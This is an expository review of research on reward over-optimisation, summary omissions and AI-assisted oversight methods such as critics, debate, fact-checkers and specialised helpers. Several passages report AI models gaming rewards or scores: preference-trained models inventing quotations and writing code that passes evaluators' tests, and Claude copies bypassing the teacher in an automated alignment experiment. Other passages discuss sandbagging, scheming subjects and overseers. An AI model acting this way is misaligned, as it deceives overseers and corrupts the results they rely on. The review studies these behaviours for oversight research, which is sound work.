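The size and direction of these errors matter more than whether they exist. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n sampling with it never does harm. Depending on the errors, quality can rise throughout as n increases, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

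### What researchers have found since

Methods without a separate reward model over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results. Correcting the training objective for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models kept closer to their starting point relied more on simple features such as length.

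Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

The reasoning starts from a simplified problem in which response quality follows a bell curve. The best of n responses is then about √(2 log n) standard deviations better than average. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about any others, so even a perfect learner can do little better than pick the best of those 2M. Limiting K has a similar effect, because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the very best responses. If K is much smaller than log M, some of the data is wasted, and if it is much larger, the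 policy is optimising against errors.

Under this rule, progress through data alone is extremely slow. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted far better than growth proportional to M or its square root, but only slightly better than growth proportional to log M, and slightly worse in some runs with noisy labels. They did not test it with human preferences or by training a policy.

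Two remedies for over-optimisation have limits. Developers can retrain the reward model on fresh human judgements as the policy changes, as Stiennon and colleagues did between batches. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Developers can also use a reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In experiments described in the survey, such models did better on test comparisons, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them.

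Some failures are harder to see than "pls halp". *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more, and the training run collapsed. A single apology is good English, so a person who saw only one response would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

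### How accurate current summaries are

Today's assistants write much better summaries than the 2020 models. Fluency is rarely a problem now, so recent studies mostly look for invented facts, omissions and conclusions that go further than the source's. These studies lag behind model releases, so the figures below describe systems that developers have since replaced.

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where mistakes matter and doctors are available to check. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on 147 summaries of patients' notes. They reported missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information only 5 times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes mentioned it. The tool used the original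 GPT-4 from March 2023, and its limit of 8,192 tokens at a time caused some of the omissions.

The physicians commented on whatever they noticed, so these counts are not error rates. Kahl and colleagues cite two earlier studies with very different figures. One found that 47% of 100 GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits left out relevant information and, according to *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), that 42% contained invented information. The other, of 450 clinical notes, reported a 3.45% omission rate and a 1.47% rate of invented facts. The figures depend heavily on what counts as an error and how thoroughly reviewers look for it, but omissions were more common than inventions every time.

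Lin and colleagues tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on longer material by having it summarise 25 hospital stays, each with about 580 sentences of notes. To find omissions, the researchers trained a small model on thousands of earlier stays to predict which sentences in the notes a doctor's summary would reflect. They took the 100 highest-ranked sentences from each stay, used Gemini to check which ones its summary missed, and showed two clinicians the ten highest-ranked missing sentences. In 24 of the 25 summaries, both clinicians confirmed at least one omission that mattered. On average, each summary had 2.8 such omissions confirmed by both clinicians and 5.6 confirmed by at least one.

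The clinicians often disagreed, which suggests that many omissions are a matter of judgement. They also saw a short, AI-written explanation of the context with each sentence, and they saw no sentences that were certainly unimportant, so nobody knows how often they would have raised a false alarm. But they reviewed only ten candidates per summary, so the true number of omissions could be higher. To count them all, clinicians would have had to read every record in full, which the researchers could not afford. Good measurements on long documents are scarce for the same reason, and even 580 sentences is short compared with an AI agent's transcript of several hundred pages.

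The study also had GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, judge the importance of the sentences in place of the specially trained model. Both clinicians then confirmed an omission in only 12 of the 25 summaries, which favours the specialised helper, at least over a small, cheap general-purpose model.

Summaries can also make a finding sound broader than it is. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They checked whether the summaries turned results about some patients into claims about patients in general, moved past-tense results into the present tense, or turned findings into recommendations. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a conclusion in one of these broader forms. Among summaries of the same abstracts, the number was 40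 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies usually made their summaries worse. The count of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek and from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by expert writers. The standard is strict because it counts changes of tense, which are often harmless, and the newest models in the study date from early 2025. But the same standard applied to the experts' summaries, which did not differ significantly from the original articles.

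### What a reader of the summary cannot notice

Someone who reads only the summary can spot bad grammar, contradictions and absurd claims, but not a plausible invented fact or a subtle change of meaning. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* gives the example of a patient who says "I think this is anxiety" and a summary that reports "Symptoms caused by anxiety." One of the summaries that Kahl and colleagues collected called a patient's heart-valve disease moderate when the cardiologist had written "severe". Because each of these errors is a statement in the summary, a careful reader can still check it against the source.

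Omissions are worse, because the reader has no claim to look up. The base model's summary of the scheduling mistake was accurate but left out that the writer had two jobs, which no reader could have worked out from the summary. To find an omission, someone has to go back to the source and decide what the summary should have included, and by then it has saved them little time.

Automatic checks have the same difficulty. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested detectors on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary included a particular fact and the other left it out. The best detector that compared the texts directly rated the summary with the omission as more suspicious 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

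Their own method changes the fact in the source, for example from "nearly three quarters" to "nearly two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should drop more if the summary contains the fact. With several changes per fact, the method reached 76–83%, depending on the language model. But merely rewording the fact also shifted the probabilities. When the researchers subtracted that effect from a simpler version of the method, its results fell from 71–78% to 59–62%. The method also needs someone to name the fact in advance, so it can't help a reader who doesn't know the fact exists.

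Training cannot simply remove omissions, because a summary has to leave most things out. Which omissions count as errors depends on what the reader needs. Kahl and colleagues attributed some of the omissions they found to the tool's single fixed prompt, because emergency physicians and family doctors look for different things in the same notes. A preference-trained summariser has learned what its labellers thought important in ordinary texts, but an overseer may care about one odd command in a long transcript, even if most readers would want it left out. The overseer will usually do better to ask about such a command directly than to ask for a summary.

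## Assistants that help people judge a model's work

An overseer who asks a model a direct question still has to judge the answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how preference training affects people's ability to do so.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, who could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Each task had 250 questions. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after preference training.

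For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, the students had checked programs in much the same way, with two or three simple tests each.

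| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. They spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. But the trained reading model invented more plausible quotations and statistics, and no longer argued for one answer and then the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed all of the students'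 tests but failed many others.

Any reader could spot the over-optimisation in the "pls halp" summaries, whereas in Wen and colleagues' experiment the evaluators liked the result. The experiment was limited in that the models had only about seven billion weights, the evaluators had little time, and the programming reward copied the evaluators' own shortcut. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the fault lay mainly in the reward. A better reward requires better judgements, and researchers have tried several ways of helping people make them.

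### Summarising a book piece by piece

Assistants can help by reducing how much a person has to read. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words, although it could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A simple program split each book into passages for the model to summarise, then joined the summaries for the model to summarise again, until one summary covered the whole book.

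At each level, labellers compared two summaries of the same input, which was either a passage or a set of lower-level summaries. They judged the summaries only against that input, so they never had to read the book. Without this method, each judgement of a whole-book summary would have cost more than 50 times as much.

For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. On average, its summaries were much worse than the labellers' own, and many read like lists of events.

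Splitting the text caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Other details matter only in combination, and the first round of summaries may leave them out because each is minor on its own. Someone who doubts a claim in the final summary can trace it back through the earlier summaries to the original text, but cannot find omissions this way.

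The experiment also helped answer whether comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations, which Stiennon and colleagues had left open. On short passages, the two were about equally useful for the first 5,000 to 10,000 demonstrations. Beyond that, comparisons improved the model more, and each took a third as long to collect as a demonstration. Wu and colleagues trained their helper specially for this task and did not test an ordinary assistant in its place.

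### Written critiques

A helper can also point out what is wrong with a model's work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. For example, when a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, a critique pointed out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

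Labellers received a passage, a question about it and a summary that answered the question, and listed every flaw they could find. Half of them also saw eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed and the ones it rated most helpful first. They could adopt a critique with a click and edit it. Labellers who saw critiques found flaws in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for those who didn't, and took little extra time.

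People who see a list of complaints might accept bad ones. To check this, the researchers had some labellers write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Other labellers found the flaw 27% of the time without help and still only 45% of the time with it. The labellers who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labellers, so the extra flaws found with help were mostly real.

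Saunders and colleagues also compared their critic with a general-purpose assistant built from the same pretrained model. Labellers found the trained critic's comments helpful more often, but the assistant's were surprisingly good for a model with no training on the task. The researchers compared only the quality of the critiques and did not measure how many hidden flaws the general assistant would have helped people find.

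### A critic trained on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a fair comparison between a specialised helper, CriticGPT, and a general one. OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The programmers then compared several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on their ratings, much as it had trained the 2020 summariser.

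The inserted bugs made the ratings more reliable because a reviewer who knows where the bug is can check whether a critique caught it. Without that knowledge, a reviewer may prefer a confident, well-written critique that misses the bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs did far worse.

CriticGPT and the ChatGPT version it was compared with started from the same checkpoint, but CriticGPT had less training after that. Both models caught many more inserted bugs than experienced human reviewers, who spent about 50 minutes on each example, and CriticGPT caught the most. A rough extrapolation suggests that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining to catch as many as CriticGPT.

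CriticGPT's advantage was less clear on naturally occurring bugs. With reinforcement learning alone, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT, though more precise. It outperformed ChatGPT only with an added search procedure, which generated 28 candidate critiques and used the reward model to choose one. When the researchers retrained ChatGPT on a scale closer to CriticGPT's, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall even without search. Specialised data therefore produced a better critic for similar amounts of training. But the 30-fold estimate also implies that a general model could match CriticGPT if it improved enough.

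The main benefit for people was that reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more comprehensive critiques than those who worked alone. The assisted reviewers were no more thorough than CriticGPT by itself, but they deleted some of its imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. The code samples were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the assisted judgements would write better code.

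### Questioning an ordinary assistant

People can also simply talk to an assistant. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using a general-purpose chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Their design, called sandwiching, uses a task on which the model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and their answers are then scored against the experts' answers.

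The participants answered either 100 multiple-choice exam questions or 100 questions about short stories, with too little time to read the stories. They could ask the assistant anything and restart the conversation when they suspected it was producing arguments for an earlier mistake.

| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
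| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the assistant did better than either did alone. Participants learned to ask the assistant for a quotation and look it up in the story, to test each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question, and to distrust the assistant's arithmetic. But when their combined vote on an exam question reached 99% confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

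The results come from just four people on each of the two tasks. The researchers excluded a fifth participant from each group because that person did better alone than the assistant did. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which strategies worked, but a real overseer has no such feedback. Because the study had no specially trained helper, it shows that a general one can be useful but not how much better a specialised one might be.

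### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Each debater has an incentive to expose the other's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In standard consultancy, that answer is wrong half the time.

Most early experiments used stories that the judge could not read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate beat consultancy in those experiments, but that its advantage shrank when judges could see the text. Part of the benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting useful passages. Consultancy also gets worse with stronger models. In earlier tests summarised in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

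In recent experiments, human judges became more accurate after a debate but not after a consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and did not improve with consultancy. But the debate group in that study started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

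Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. One model solved a programming or logic problem, another said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. They tested five combinations of ordinary models. In three, debate raised the judge's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, in which the solver defended its own solution. This was mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two combinations, debate made no difference.

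Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just reporting them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests why weak AI judges may gain less from debate than people do, since a judge gets little from hearing both sides if it doesn't check the arguments.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. This kind of debate is therefore close to what CriticGPT does. None of the debaters had special training for the role, so the study leaves open whether training could give a critic the advantage it needs.

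### Help with checking facts

Google DeepMind built a specialised fact-checker for people who rate its Gemini models. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) described the main difficulty as getting people to trust such a helper the right amount. They may follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right.

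Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested the fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. Alone, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using the human vote for those sentences produced about 30 more correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

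The researchers then gave raters nine different views of the fact-checker's output on those 280 difficult sentences. Only the view with search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, improved individual raters' accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did much better when the verdict was right and much worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve. Showing raters two opposing reports, as in a debate, did not help either.

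Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with majority votes from raters who saw the quotations. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no help. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and raters did worse when they were shown verdicts with confidence scores.

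A follow-up with general-purpose helpers had the same problem. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning, bias, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Without help, votes of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. But on 12.7% of all questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have been right 78.0% of the time.

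Some raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with short reasons. Others worked through smaller questions that Gemini had prepared and mostly filled in. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%. But on questions that the helper's model got wrong on its own, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini. Help made people agree with the model more, even when it was wrong, which is when an overseer needs them to disagree.

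The comparison between assisted and unassisted raters was observational, so other differences could explain part of the drop. Because the two studies used different tasks and displays, they cannot show whether the specialised fact-checker was better than a general model. They do suggest that how a helper presents its findings matters a great deal, whether the helper is specialised or general.

### Learning from a few expert judgements

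Sometimes only a few experts can judge a model's work well, and they have little time. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether a cheaper model could learn to grade in the expert's place. A version of Claude Opus served as the "expert", writing a detailed assessment of each output and giving it a score. Ye and Benton trained one policy, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, to plan alignment experiments. In each case, the grader was the same model as the policy.

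The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. They then measured what share of the resulting improvement other methods could recover.

| Grader | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Model with prompts based on expert assessments | up to 35% | about 35% |
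| Model fine-tuned on expert assessments | 80–100% | 100% |

This comparison does separate a prompted helper from a trained one, because both are the same model. The fine-tuned graders did clearly better than the prompted ones, though they also used more of the expert's time. Fine-tuning needed about one twentieth as many assessments as direct training to recover 80% on stories, while prompting used one fiftieth. More assessments would probably not have closed the gap, because prompting improved little after the first round. Fine-tuning also worked much better on the expert's full written assessments than on scores alone.

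Both graders replaced the expert during training rather than helping a person reach a judgement. Because Claude Opus defined what counted as good, the experiment cannot show how well the method would capture a human expert's standards.

### General-purpose models as researchers and supervisors

By 2026, researchers were also giving general-purpose models whole oversight tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people supervising something more capable than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

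Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude, which had computers to run experiments and a shared forum, reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it brought no significant improvement.

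Some copies tried to game the score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it bypassed the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. The researchers were able to catch and disqualify such attempts because they still understood the methods, but they warn that this may become harder. The research problem also suited automation unusually well, since a program could score every idea.

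In a different experiment, *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) had models supervise agents as they worked in the simulated back office of an online shop. The agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. Before each irreversible action, a supervisor saw the record so far and could replace the action with another, once per run. The supervisor was not told whether the run would fail.

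To measure the effect, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment of the intervention and let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from the agent's own. If four of the first five continuations succeeded and one of the second five, the intervention earned 80 − 20 = 60 points. The researchers also deducted 5 points for each intervention. The supervisor therefore got no credit for failures that the agent would have recovered from by itself.

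Five general-purpose models supervised 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 29.1 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with openly available weights, averaged 27.5, a difference too small to show which was better. The other three, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, scored between 18.1 and 21.7. The two leaders wrote far more reasoning before each decision than the others, which may matter more for this task than a model's size or reputation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had produced some of the failing runs.

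GPT-6.1 Sol was better at explaining an agent's failures than at preventing them. When it saw a complete run and knew that the run had failed, its corrections raised the agent's success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 points when it supervised the same runs live. During live supervision, it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards.

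Canale and Soulis tested no specially trained supervisor, and their agents made honest mistakes and did not try to hide them. Failures were also far more common than an overseer would normally expect. Of the 25 runs that were going to succeed, one of the two leading supervisors interrupted 2 and the other interrupted 3. At those rates, if only one run in 500 were going to fail, either supervisor would raise at least 40 false alarms for every failure it caught.

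## The argument for specialised helpers

The supervisors in the online-shop experiment and the copies of Claude that did alignment research were ordinary models that did useful work with no training for the role. But Jacob Steinhardt argued in January 2026 that such help will come too late, and that researchers should train AI models specifically for oversight.

Steinhardt has a stake in this conclusion as a co-founder of Transluce, a nonprofit that builds specialised helpers. Schwettmann, also of Transluce, had made a shorter version of the same argument in November 2025. Transluce reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees, 6% from donations by OpenAI employees, and none from AI developers as organisations. Its research programme gives it a reason to prefer specialised helpers to general ones, but the donations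 don't obviously do so.

### From uneven abilities to oversight data

People now oversee AI by comparing outputs during training and running tests afterwards, sometimes with a chatbot's help. As the models improve, their mistakes get harder to spot. Steinhardt argues that off-the-shelf assistants can't solve this, because they will be superhuman at oversight only once general AI is superhuman, and by then the models that need oversight will be superhuman too.

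As stated, this is too strong. In OpenAI's 2024 experiment with planted bugs, ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of them than experienced human reviewers did, though it was not superhuman in general. Steinhardt's next premise helps explain this result. AI abilities are uneven, so a model can excel at one task and do badly at a closely related one. Steinhardt concludes that some models will be better at doing a task than at helping a person oversee it, but the bug experiment shows that the unevenness can also favour the overseer. Either way, someone who relies on an off-the-shelf model gets whatever mix of abilities general training produces.

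Steinhardt observes that AI has improved fastest where training data is most plentiful, as in programming, which has huge public collections of code, and mathematics, where models can practise without limit. If plentiful data causes this improvement, a developer who wants better oversight should produce large amounts of oversight data.

That would be impractical if people had to label it all. But Steinhardt argues that most oversight findings are hard to make and easy to check. For example, it may take a long search to find a situation in which a coding assistant slips malware into a user's program, but confirming the finding only requires running the assistant and inspecting its code. A judge model can often inspect the code, so a program can reward a helper for each confirmed finding, much as it would reward a model for a correct answer in mathematics. Transluce has trained helpers this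 way to search for harmful behaviour, covering more than 40 million tokens of text.

The same structure exists inside a model. A direction is a pattern in a list of activations, and it may correspond to a concept. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write text that strongly produces a given direction in the subject model. Training needed no human labels because the reward was the cosine similarity between the given direction and the activations the text produced. This measure is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Anyone can check an answer by running the subject model once on the text. The trained model matched unseen activations better than a search through existing text did, and its texts activated 89% of a set of features not used in its training.

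However, an easy check only confirms what a helper has found and doesn't reveal what it has missed. For example, a helper can prove that a coding assistant is able to insert malware by finding one malicious program, but it can't rule this out by finding a thousand harmless ones. In the terms used for the repair agent, easy checking gives a helper high precision but leaves its recall unknown.

### Separating oversight from general ability

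If all these premises hold, researchers can at least partly decouple oversight from general ability. A helper would need to be superhuman only at helping people oversee other models, and it could reach that level before general AI became superhuman at everything else. Steinhardt also sees a political benefit. Independent groups could do leading safety work without racing to build the strongest general models, and without the conflict of interest that a company has when it tests its own products.

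Steinhardt's main evidence is that a small model trained to describe neurons outperformed GPT-4, which was probably at least ten times its size. CriticGPT's lead over ordinary ChatGPT, equivalent to roughly 30 times as much pretraining, is similar evidence from another organisation. But if the effective amount of training behind general models grew fivefold a year, they would close a 30-fold gap in about two years, unless someone retrained the specialist from a newer general model.

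Retraining specialists that way would keep them ahead, but they would depend on progress in general-purpose models. A general-purpose developer could also add the same oversight data to its own training, so the ability would still come from specialised data but would not require a specialised model. The argument is therefore stronger for producing oversight data than for building a separate helper.

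### Two exceptions to a concession

Steinhardt concedes that general-purpose assistants already have summarisation built in, and traces that ability to the 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues. The case for specialised explainers then rests on the two exceptions introduced earlier: rare events in huge records, and activations.

The rare-event exception is partly a matter of volume. One collection of agent transcripts in Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing them, can contain 400 million tokens, so even an assistant that could read a million tokens at a time would need 400 separate readings. Vague descriptions make the task harder. Schwettmann points out that people struggle to agree on what counts as sycophancy, so an overseer who asks for "sycophantic replies" hasn't yet specified which replies to return. A general assistant could in principle handle both problems by reading transcripts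 one by one and asking the overseer to clarify the request, so the exception depends on how accurately and cheaply each kind of helper does the work.

Activations are a different kind of input from text, and an assistant that has only ever read text has no way to use them. There are also a great many of them. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has about 2.3 million neurons, and each produces a new value for every token the model processes.

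### Three questions about three kinds of data

Steinhardt extends the argument beyond these exceptions with a grid. Its columns are three questions an overseer might ask: what happened, what could have happened, and why it happened. Its rows are three sources of data about a model: its behaviour, internal representations and training data.

| | What happened? | What could have happened? | Why did it happen? |
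|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Find what an agent did in its transcripts | Search for prompts that cause a given behaviour | Change part of a prompt and see whether the behaviour changes |
| Internal representations | Describe which inputs activate a neuron | Search for inputs that produce a given internal state | Trace which internal features led to an output |
| Training data | Find the examples about biosecurity in a training set | Search for training data that would teach a given behaviour | Trace a behaviour to the training examples behind it |

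To find out what happened with the agent that repairs software overnight, the overseer might search last month's transcripts for every deleted test. To find out what could have happened, the overseer would look for an instruction that leads the agent to delete a test, even if nobody has given that instruction yet. To find out why the agent deletes tests, the overseer would start with a suspected cause, such as a tight deadline in the instructions, and run the same repairs with and without it to see whether the agent deletes tests less often without the deadline.

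Each question needs its own kind of check. A judge model can confirm that an instruction led to a deletion, and an experiment can test a suspected cause. Steinhardt adds that a good investigator would list rival explanations and design experiments to tell them apart.

The check on whether a summary reports what happened is weaker. Steinhardt reasons that if a summary leaves out something important, another summary could alert a person to the omission and would then win the comparison. That only works if a competing summary includes the missing event. If both omit it, a person who has not read the record will choose between them on other grounds.

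Steinhardt expects progress on one question to help with the others. For example, a helper that provokes more instances of a behaviour gives other helpers more material to analyse, and good descriptions of internal features make it easier to trace which features caused an output. This would be a reason to train one helper on many oversight tasks instead of a separate one for each.

### Findings that are hard to check, and subjects that deceive

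A reader who welcomed the agenda asked what happens when findings are hard to check. A model might cheat on a programming task in ways that expert programmers miss, or quietly do worse than it could at safety research, where nobody knows how good the work should have been. A judge model cannot provide a reliable reward in such cases.

Steinhardt replied that complicated properties should break down into simpler ones that people can verify. A good enough helper might understand the individual concepts in a model's hidden reasoning and how they fit together, even if nobody could verify the reasoning as a whole. Steinhardt expressed this as a hope, but OpenAI's earlier book summariser, which also split a hard task into checkable pieces, missed some details that mattered only in combination. A helper might likewise miss cheating made up of steps that each look innocent.

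The same reader objected that the argument assumes a cooperative subject, whereas a sufficiently capable model could learn to deceive even an overseer that is superhuman at grading outputs. Steinhardt answered that a sufficiently powerful overseer could hopefully catch a scheming subject. The overseer itself might also scheme, but helpers can be much smaller than the most advanced models, which makes them less likely to develop strange properties of their own.

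The first half of that answer largely restates the goal. Whether an overseer is powerful enough depends on how fast its abilities grow compared with the subject's, which the grid does not establish. The reader also pointed out that using a helper only for audits gives the subject less opportunity to learn how to fool it, but does less good than training models on its verdicts could. The second half has become less convincing, because Transluce was training helpers with up to 1.1 trillion weights by September 2026.

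### Do new inputs require a separate model?

Overseers may not need a separate model to read activations, even if no ordinary assistant can read them. Chatbots that once accepted only text now accept images, because developers trained them on both. A developer could similarly train a general assistant on activations. Or a small specialised tool could turn activations into text for a general assistant to interpret, which is roughly what Feng's model makes possible.

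A third option is to train the subject model to answer questions about itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), whose code Transluce hosts, describes an experiment with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. The researchers added an observer role to the usual user and assistant roles. The observer sees the conversation so far and answers questions about the assistant in the third person, such as whether it has just lied. Because the observer and assistant run on the same network, the observer has access to the internal calculations behind the assistant's reply without a separate tool for reading activations.

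The observer learned from questions whose answers the researchers could check. In some, it saw a prompt and predicted a fact about the assistant's reply, and the researchers compared its prediction with five sampled replies. In others, it saw only the reply and had to infer a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The training also included regular practice at reproducing the assistant's original outputs, so that the assistant would not change while the observer learned about it.

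The researchers then tested several methods on kinds of misconduct outside the training data, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random example of misconduct as more suspicious than a random innocent one (guessing gives 0.5).

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer role in the subject model | 0.907 |
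| Same kind of training, applied to the assistant role | 0.877 |
| Subject model trained to be generally honest | 0.864 |
| Stronger separate model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle, a type of activation explainer | 0.796 |
| Untrained assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger separate models, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The best overseer in this experiment had specialised training but was not a separate model. The last row suggests that the observer gained from sharing the assistant's weights, because two larger models did far worse with the same training data. But the larger models also did worse than the separate model that read transcripts without that training. The observer's data may have suited them poorly, so the gap probably overstates the value of shared weights.

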